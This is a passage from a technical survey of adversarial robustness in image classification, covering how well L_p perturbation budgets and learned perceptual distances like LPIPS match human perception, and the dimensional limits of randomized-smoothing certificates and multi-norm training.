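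Of the measures Sen and colleagues compared, L_3 fitted the data best, though still poorly. A norm between L_2 and L_∞ is a plausible compromise. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already called L_∞ "reasonable but arbitrary", because people respond to the number of changed pixels as well as to the largest change. But the ranking is weaker evidence than the failed tests, because Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the length of the original image instead of by the average distance, so a measure could score well just by giving small values. The study also used only three photographs.

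### Changes within the budget that alter the right answer

A visible change does not invalidate a test if the correct answer stays the same. A change within the budget that alters an image's correct answer is a more serious problem, because a model that is robust to the change will keep its original answer, which is now wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues searched for such changes to handwritten digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, after allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the budget. For L_0, they tried to have the program copy only the parts of the difference that mattered. One author also altered digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

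| Change | Success rate, by program | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L_0, 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| L_∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L_∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These results also qualify the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that no two MNIST digits of different classes were closer than 0.737 in L_∞. MNIST digits are neat, centred and nearly pure black and white. People can also read digits that MNIST lacks, such as a 3 with an added grey stroke, and some of these lie within 0.3 of a digit with another label.

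Robust models did worse on these images than an ordinary network. For the successful changes with an L_∞ length of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the same label as people on 33% of the images, while a network trained to resist perturbations of that size did so on none. For the L_0 changes, the ordinary network matched people's labels on 80% and a model designed to resist L_0 perturbations on 38%.

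Even a model with a mathematical guarantee can disagree with people about an image's label. One model is proven to give the original label for 87% of test digits under every L_∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 images made by the program at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes within the limit.

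Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can learn to ignore such meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test digits because the data contain shortcuts. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and an L_∞ perturbation of 0.4 hardly affects this clue. Few people would use it to recognize an 8. Training with slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

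*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, which is smaller than the budgets used for digits. Its best classifier labelled 73.7% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then labelled the 2,629 altered images that this classifier got wrong.

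They judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had in effect drawn another object. The rest were unclear.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would classify the remaining 7,371 images correctly. Their projected model accuracy levels off near 90% too as models and datasets grow. They concluded that no model can reach 100% on this test and proposed removing the invalid images. Without those images, their model's score rises to 79.5%.

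These figures are rough because there were only three human raters, all from the research team. The images also came from attacks on an unusually robust model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research that found perturbations aimed at robust networks mislead people more often than those aimed at ordinary networks.

### What an L_p budget is still good for

An L_p budget can expose a model's errors without matching human perception. If every change within the budget leaves the correct answer the same, any failure there is a real error, even if other harmless changes, such as rotations, fall outside the budget. In the terms used by Sharif and colleagues, the test requires a small distance to be sufficient, but not necessary, for keeping the correct answer.

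The usual budget for small photographs comes close to meeting this condition. The 727 invalid images are about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, but the ordinary network tested by Yang and colleagues failed on every image at the same budget, so invalid images can't explain most of those failures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) also describes the usual L_2 and L_∞ threat models as near subsets of the changes that people can't see.

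Some norms are better than others for identifying altered images that should keep the original's label, which Ian Goodfellow's lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls "propagating labels". The lecture leaves out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, and gives an example of a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.2 apart in L_2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.25, the L_∞ limit that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, is a change of length 7 in L_2 and usually leaves the digit readable. An L_2 limit that allows this change would also allow the 7 to become a 9.

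Few researchers have defended their choice in this way. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks, 27 of which used L_p norms. Half of those followed earlier papers in using the norms, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

The defence works better for testing than for training. A model that fails within a small budget has a flaw, but training it to pass can create other flaws. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that had been altered so that their correct label changed. Even networks trained with L_∞ budgets below 0.1 disagreed with people more often than a network trained without adversarial examples. Passing the test is also little evidence that a model can handle changes outside the budget. A network that resists every L_∞ perturbation of 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the picture by a few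 degrees.

### How a learned perceptual distance works

Researchers have looked for measures that agree better with people, such as SSIM, but Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM has the same two faults as L_p norms. A slightly rotated photograph of a horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Swapping the faces of two actors gave an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise to the same picture gave a lower score of 0.87.

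Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because you could use it to label any new image correctly by finding the nearest of a set of stored examples, one from each class. This condition is stricter than a threat model needs, since it applies to distances between all pictures of cats, while a budget only has to separate harmless from harmful changes to one picture.

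LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures distance with a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Feed both images to a network trained to classify pictures, and record the outputs of its layers. At each position in the image, a layer produces a list of numbers that describe features such as edges and textures.
2. Scale each list to have L_2 length 1.
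3. Divide all the numbers from a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the numbers from all layers into one long vector for each image. LPIPS is the L_2 distance between the two vectors.

The original version also weights each feature to match people's judgements of similarity. Both versions still use a norm, but apply it to features instead of pixels. Each feature depends on a group of neighbouring pixels, so a stroke generally produces a different LPIPS distance from the same changes scattered as specks.

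Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the usual L_p budget with a limit on LPIPS. This limit is harder to work with because the set of permitted images is no longer a simple ball. Their strongest attack searches for an image that makes the model err, and penalizes images whose LPIPS distance exceeds the limit. They also trained the model to correctly classify images altered by a faster version of this attack.

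They tested the trained model on photographs from 100 classes with five kinds of attack: L_2, L_∞, small spatial distortions, colour changes, and changes to the data in a JPEG file. A photograph counted as a success only if the model classified it correctly under all five.

| Training | Accuracy under all five attacks |
|---|---|
| L_∞ perturbations | 0.5% |
| L_2 perturbations | 12.3% |
| LPIPS perturbations | 32.5% |

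The gain is large, especially since training with LPIPS used none of the five attacks. But the model still failed on about two thirds of the photographs, and the strongest attack with an LPIPS limit reduced the accuracy of the most robust model in the study to 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues also asked people online whether they could see seven kinds of perturbation, and found that LPIPS matched their answers well.

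### Fooling a perceptual distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. Sen and colleagues had already found signs of this problem with a simpler measure, the distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. When the median participant first noticed a change to the macaw photograph, this distance was 1.8 for scattered red values but 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation. Of all the measures they compared, it matched human perception worst.

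In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for L_∞ perturbations of up to 0.05 that made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. For nearly all the photographs they tested, the distance rose above 0.5, the level at which they expected people to see a difference. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but the changes may be more visible than that, because 0.05 is almost 13 steps of 1/255 and the median participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed a change to the whole panda photograph at 9.5 steps. Still, the altered photographs showed the same things as the originals, so LPIPS greatly exaggerated the difference.

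They also measured how well LPIPS agrees with people about which of two distorted images is closer to the original. For distortions produced by neural networks, its score fell from 83.5% to 70.0% when an attacker altered one of the images by up to 8/255. Ghazanfari and colleagues then trained a more robust version, R-LPIPS, on such attacks. Its score still fell from 83.0% to 75.2%, so the training removed less than half of the drop.

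An attacker who must stay within a distance limit benefits more from a distance that is too small than from one that is too large. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked two models trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method, limiting the attacks with R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. With this change, the better model's accuracy fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under one attack and from 9.8% to 0.2% under another. They conclude that attacks based on R-LPIPS easily break the defence. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the limit was 0.5 for both distances. R-LPIPS usually gives smaller values for the same perturbation, so the same limit probably permits larger changes.

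Newer distances use larger networks but can have the same weakness. CLIP is a widely used network that learns to match images with captions. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that distances based on ordinary CLIP networks agree with people in 82% to 87% of comparisons without an attack and in almost none under attack. DreamSim, a more recent perceptual distance, drops from about 94% to almost zero. Training CLIP networks to resist perturbations improves the distances based on them even without an attack, on all six parts of a standard collection of human judgements.

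Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a possible reason why ordinary CLIP features are so easy to fool in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until CLIP matched them to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it typically matches real photographs to simple captions. These images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of scene. A caption of random letters gave much the same result. CLIP evidently matches a caption to a vast range of images that people would never associate with it. The study doesn't test perceptual distances, but a distance built on the same features could plausibly have the same problem.

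A distance can still be useful when nobody is trying to fool it. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared three learned distances, DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS, on 10,000 pairs of image patches. A good distance should place two patches of the same texture closer to each other than to a computer-made imitation, even though their pixels don't line up. DreamSim did this most consistently.

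In recent robustness tests, researchers have used perceptual distances alongside an L_p budget. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, limits the L_∞ norm of its perturbations and reports the average LPIPS and SSIM for each budget.

| L_∞ budget | LPIPS (0 means identical) | SSIM (1 means identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
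| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The averages for 8/255 are close to the LPIPS of 0.067 mentioned earlier from *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, which also reports an SSIM of 0.892 for that budget. *RAID* treats a lower LPIPS only as lower measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the changes. To find out what people can see, researchers still have to ask them, as Sharif and colleagues recommended in 2018.

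## Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

A model that resists small changes in one norm may fail under changes that are small in another. A proof can guarantee robustness up to a certified radius, a perturbation size in a stated norm below which the model's answer for an image cannot change. A certified radius in one norm always implies one in every other norm, because the norm inequalities limit how much a vector's length can differ between norms. But the implied radius can be very small. Each row of this table starts from a radius equal to a commonly used perturbation budget for 32 by 32 colour images.

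| Certified radius | Implied in L_1 | Implied in L_2 | Implied in L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 of 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.8/255 |
| L_2 of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L_∞ of 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Converting a robustness guarantee to a norm with smaller p leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged, because a vector's L_1 length is never below its L_2 or L_∞ length. Converting to a larger p divides the radius by √d, or by d when going from L_1 to L_∞. None of the three guarantees (L_1, L_2 or L_∞) covers the usual perturbation budget in either of the other norms.

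### How randomised smoothing works

Most research on these conversions concerns randomised smoothing, a way to turn any classifier into one with a certified L_2 radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on two earlier proofs and obtained the largest radius that the method can justify. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
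2. Let an ordinary model, the base classifier, label every noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most frequent label.
3. From the votes, compute a cautious lower estimate, P, of the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If P is above 1/2, the certified L_2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P),

where Φ⁻¹(P) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share P of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and 97.7% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(P) is 2 and the radius is 0.5.

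The proof is based on the base classifier that would lose the most votes when an attacker shifts the image. Among all classifiers with the same vote share P, this is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(P) standard deviations from the image. A shift of length R brings the image to the boundary, where the vote is tied. Every other base classifier with the same vote share keeps its majority for all shifts shorter than R.

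The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L_2 length of about 97, while the radius in the example is 0.5. The radius is so much smaller because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 along any one direction, including the direction of the attacker's change.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each photograph to pick a label and 100,000 more to estimate how often the classifier chose it, which took 110 seconds per photograph. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. They also had to train the base classifier on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may fail on noisy ones.

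### Converting the radius to L_∞

Dividing an L_2 radius by √d converts it to an L_∞ radius. As in the earlier table of L_2 budgets, an L_2 radius of 0.5 becomes 2.3/255 for a 32 by 32 colour image but only 0.33/255, less than one step in pixel value, for a 224 by 224 one.

The next table applies the conversion to Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

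| L_2 radius | Noise (σ) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Implied L_∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

The 49% result was a considerable achievement in L_2, since no other method at the time had certified a classifier on full-size ImageNet photographs. It guarantees very little in L_∞, because an L_2 ball needs a radius of 12.2 to contain every perturbation allowed by the common L_∞ budget of 8/255, and the largest radius in the table is a quarter of that.

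More noise would increase the radius, but the amount required is unrealistic. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius that can be guaranteed is only about 3.8σ. A radius of 12.2 therefore needs σ of at least 3.2, when the whole range from black to white is 1. Using a billion copies would raise the limit only to about 5.7σ. For a 32 by 32 image, a budget of 8/255 needs σ of at least 0.46 with 100,000 copies, which is heavy but not absurd.

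A single L_2 radius could in principle cover several norms. For a 32 by 32 colour image, a radius just above 7.7 would include every change within 8/255 in L_∞, 0.5 in L_2 or 20 pixels in L_0. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies of the image would take noise with σ of about 2.

### Why the votes cannot justify more

Two simple base classifiers show why the votes alone don't justify a better bound than dividing by √d. The division looks wasteful because it assumes that the attacker's best L_∞ perturbation is also the longest one in L_2.

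Suppose two linear classifiers each have their decision boundary at an L_2 distance of 0.5 from the same 224 by 224 image. The first looks at a single colour value, as in the earlier example, and changes its answer if that value falls by 0.5, which is more than 127 steps of 1/255. The second adds up all 150,528 colour values and changes its answer if every value falls by about a third of a step, so an L_∞ attacker can fool it with a much smaller change. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, both classifiers give their original answer for 97.7% of the noisy copies. Because their votes on these copies are split the same way, an L_∞ certificate based only on the votes has to allow for the second classifier.

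A small certified radius therefore doesn't show that a model is weak. The one-value classifier is very robust in L_∞, but smoothing can't detect this.

### Would another kind of noise help?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020, four groups published results that make this unlikely for L_∞.

Blum and colleagues considered every possible noise distribution, as long as it is the same for every image. They required a guarantee that holds for any base classifier and any image: whenever the leading label's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than δ, no perturbation with an L_p length of up to ε may change the answer. For p above 2, they proved that the variance of the noise in at least 99% of the colour values must then grow at least in proportion to

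ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − δ)/δ².

For L_∞ the variance grows as d, so the standard deviation grows as √d.

Their proof begins with a base classifier built to tell noisy copies of the original image from noisy copies of the altered one. If the copies were easy to tell apart, the guarantee would fail for this classifier. The noise must therefore spread widely along every perturbation the attacker may use, in proportion to that perturbation's L_2 length. In L_∞, the longest perturbations change every value by +ε or −ε and have L_2 length ε√d. At least d/2 of these can be at right angles to one another, like (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane. The noise must spread widely in all these directions at once, so by Pythagoras its total variance is large.

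The theorem's growth rate is more impressive than its constant. For an L_∞ radius of 8/255 and δ = 0.5, the bound requires root-mean-square noise of at least 0.09 per colour value for images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.61 for images of 224 by 224. Gaussian noise would need about 2.6 and 18 to give the same guarantee. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants and conclude only that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal.

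They also tested that approach on CIFAR-10 photographs with an L_∞ radius of 2/255, training against L_2 perturbations of up to 0.435, which is 2/255 multiplied by √d. Their method did better than the published methods they compared it with, but they presented the test as a sign that even at 2/255, smoothing may struggle to reach a certified accuracy of 70%.

The most general limit comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They let the noise depend on the image in any way and limit the certificate only by what it may use, namely the probabilities of the labels. They also require that smoothing keep images distinguishable: for any two images at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base classifier must still get noticeably different vote shares. With two classes and a fixed margin of votes, the certified L_p radius is then at most a constant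 times

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

The limit on the radius shrinks as 1/√d for L_∞ but stays constant for L_1 and L_2. Gaussian noise reaches these limits up to a constant factor, so no other noise can give a radius that scales better with d.

The requirement on distinguishable images, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is stricter than it sounds because it covers even two images that differ in only one colour value, black in one and white in the other. A photo classifier seldom needs to detect such a difference, and noise that preserves it can't be very strong.

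The other two papers are narrower in scope. Kumar and colleagues studied generalised Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace, normal and uniform noise. Hayes (2020) reports in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* that they found the certified L_p radius falls as d^(1/p − 1/2).

Hayes used the same family but compared two noise distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. He found that the certified radius shrinks to zero as p grows. This shrinkage is a limitation of his particular bound, which for every p above 2 also contains terms in smaller norms. For p = 3, for example, it also limits the L_1 length of the perturbation.

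That extra limit makes some of his results look better than they are. With a noise scale of 1 and 99% of the votes, he reports an L_3 radius of about 0.86 for a CIFAR-10 image, but only for perturbations whose L_1 length is also below 0.86. Every vector with an L_1 length below 0.86 also has an L_3 length below 0.86, so this is effectively an L_1 guarantee. Without the L_1 limit, his formula gives an L_3 radius of only 0.007. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation and vote share would give about 0.37 after conversion from L_2. His result is the weakest evidence of the four that smoothing itself is at fault.

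### Noise for L_1 attacks

The shape of the noise does matter for L_1. Yang and colleagues found that the best noise against an L_1 attacker is uniform over a cube, which means adding independent uniform noise to each colour value.

If the noise in each value is uniform between −λ and λ, moving the image by r along one coordinate shifts the cube of noisy copies by r and puts a share r/(2λ) of them outside the old cube. Splitting the same total r among several coordinates puts no larger share outside. At most that share of the votes can change, so the certified L_1 radius is 2λ(P − 1/2) in any dimension.

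On ImageNet at an L_1 radius of 4, the previous best certified accuracy was 14%, with Laplace noise. Uniform noise raised it to 25%, and a further change to the training raised it to 39%. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10 were 3%, 18% and 28%. ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 images, yet the radii are of the same order, as expected from the constant limit for L_1.

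Each colour value can change by at most 1, so an L_1 radius of 4 also covers any change to three values, and therefore to one whole pixel. For an ImageNet photograph, the largest L_∞ ball that fits inside this L_1 ball has a radius of less than a hundredth of a step.

For L_∞, the ideal noise shape is a many-sided solid that is hard to sample from, but in high dimensions a sphere is nearly as good. On CIFAR-10, spherically symmetric noise gave better L_∞ certificates than cube-shaped noise. This is further evidence that Gaussian noise isn't the main problem.

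### The same exponent in two places

The exponent 1/p − 1/2 has appeared before, in the law for the gap between the farthest and the nearest of several random points. Both times it comes from a vector whose coordinates are all equally large. For such a vector, the L_p length divided by the L_2 length is

d^(1/p − 1/2).

A vector with d equal coordinates has an L_p norm d^(1/p − 1/2) times its L_2 norm, and this ratio applies to both data distances and robustness certificates. The difference between two random points has many coordinates of similar typical size, so the spread of L_p distances is roughly this ratio times the spread of L_2 distances, which stays the same as d grows. For certificates with p above 2, the perturbation with the largest L_2 norm within a given L_p budget has equal coordinates. The certified L_p radius is therefore the same ratio times the L_2 radius, which is fixed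 by σ and the votes.

The two laws stop agreeing below p = 2. The gap between L_1 distances grows as √d, but the certified L_1 radius stays constant. An L_1 attacker gets the longest L_2 perturbation by putting the whole budget into a single coordinate, which makes its L_1 and L_2 lengths equal. The differences between random data points, however, are spread over all the coordinates.

So the limits on smoothing come from the gap between norms, not from distance concentration. They hold even for a single image, with no other data to compare it with.

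### More pixels can tolerate more noise

Blum and colleagues conclude that in high enough dimension the noise will drown out the useful information in an image. Whether this happens depends on what the extra dimensions contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image remains recognisable under stronger noise.

If we copy each pixel of a 32 by 32 image into a 7 by 7 block, averaging the 49 copies divides the standard deviation of the noise by 7, so the enlarged image tolerates σ = 1.75 as well as the small one tolerates 0.25. When the top class gets 97.7% of the votes, the certified L_2 radius rises from 0.5 to 3.5. Dividing by √d gives an L_∞ radius of 2.3/255 for both images. The noise has grown as √d, as the theorem of Blum and colleagues requires, but no information has been lost.

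Real photographs lie somewhere between this case and one in which every pixel carries separate information. In the ImageNet results above, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 67% to 44%. Enough noise evidently makes these photographs harder to classify, even though each has 150,528 coordinates.

Later methods try to use this redundancy by adding noise in a space of fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes directions in which the data hardly vary but which an attacker could still exploit. Changes along a removed direction don't affect the classifier's output, so the certified region is unbounded in that direction. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and proves an L_2 radius for the original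 image.

However, a larger certified region doesn't necessarily mean a larger L_∞ radius. The radius depends on the worst perturbation, which may lie entirely in the directions that remain. For instance, averaging blocks of pixels leaves uniform brightening unchanged.

### Certificates designed for L_∞

The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies only to certificates based solely on label probabilities. They mention that collecting more information about the base classifier is one way to avoid this limit while keeping the smoothing. An existing algorithm that does this gave larger radii but was 100 times slower. Their theorem also assumes two classes. A method that used several classes jointly might do better, though current methods compare only the top two.

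Bound propagation can also certify an answer, using the network's weights. A program starts with the range each colour value can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes the range of every unit in the next layer. If a unit computes a weighted sum with weights w, its output can move by at most ε · ‖w‖_1 either way. The program then does the same for each later layer. The answer is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

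This method can distinguish the one-value classifier from the brightness classifier because it uses their weights, but its bounds are loose. Suppose two units output the same colour value and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that keeps only a separate range for each unit allows it to be anywhere from −2ε to 2ε. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

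Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had made these layer-by-layer methods work on networks large enough for ImageNet. Exact methods, which always find an adversarial perturbation if one exists, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units.

A network can also be designed so that its L_∞ robustness follows directly from its structure. Each unit stores a vector w and outputs the L_∞ distance between w and its input, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by at most ε in L_∞ moves each unit's output by at most ε. A layer's output vector therefore also moves by at most ε in L_∞, and the same holds after any number of layers. If the correct label's score leads by m, no perturbation with L_∞ norm below m/2 can change the answer, and this bound has no factor of √d.

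The drawback is that each unit responds only to whichever input has the largest difference. Training by gradients also adjusts only that input's weight, which probably makes such a network harder to train than an ordinary one.

### Training against several norms

Instead of proving a guarantee, one can train a model on perturbations from several norms, for example by attacking each training image in every norm and using the perturbation that increases the model's loss the most. Tramèr and Boneh showed in 2019 that robustness to different kinds of perturbation can conflict.

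A small example shows the conflict clearly. The data are grey images of 32 by 32 pixels in two equally common classes, A and B. One corner pixel is white in class A and black in class B. Each of the other 1,023 pixels is drawn uniformly at random, from between 0.2 and 0.8 in class B and from the same range shifted up by 8/255 in class A.

- A model that checks only the corner pixel is always right, even under L_∞ perturbations of 8/255. Changing that one pixel defeats it.
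- A model that adds up the other pixels is right about 99.8% of the time, and still 99.7% if an attacker changes any one pixel. An L_∞ perturbation of 8/255 can make the background of one class look exactly like that of the other.

No model can resist both attacks. Darkening the background of a class A image by 8/255 produces a white corner on a class B background, and so does turning the corner of a class B image white. The two kinds of altered image follow the same distribution, so a model can only guess which class an image came from. Its accuracy is therefore at most 50% when the attacker can use either attack, although each attack is easy to resist on its own.

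Such weak background evidence becomes more useful in high dimensions. With 49 times as many pixels, a brightness difference of just over 1/255 would identify the class equally well, and an L_∞ budget of that size would be enough to reverse that difference.

The conflict disappears if the images also contain evidence that neither attacker can remove. Suppose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is brighter by 0.5 in class A. Changing one pixel, or every pixel by 8/255, hardly affects the patch, so a model that relies on it resists both attacks. How much robustness in one norm reduces robustness in another therefore depends on the evidence in the images as well as on the norms.

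Testing each norm separately can hide the conflict. A model that withstands each of three attacks on 70% of images may withstand all three on anywhere from 10% to 70% of them, depending on how much the failures overlap. Distinguishing these cases requires a test that counts an image as a success only if the model withstands every attack on it, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used.
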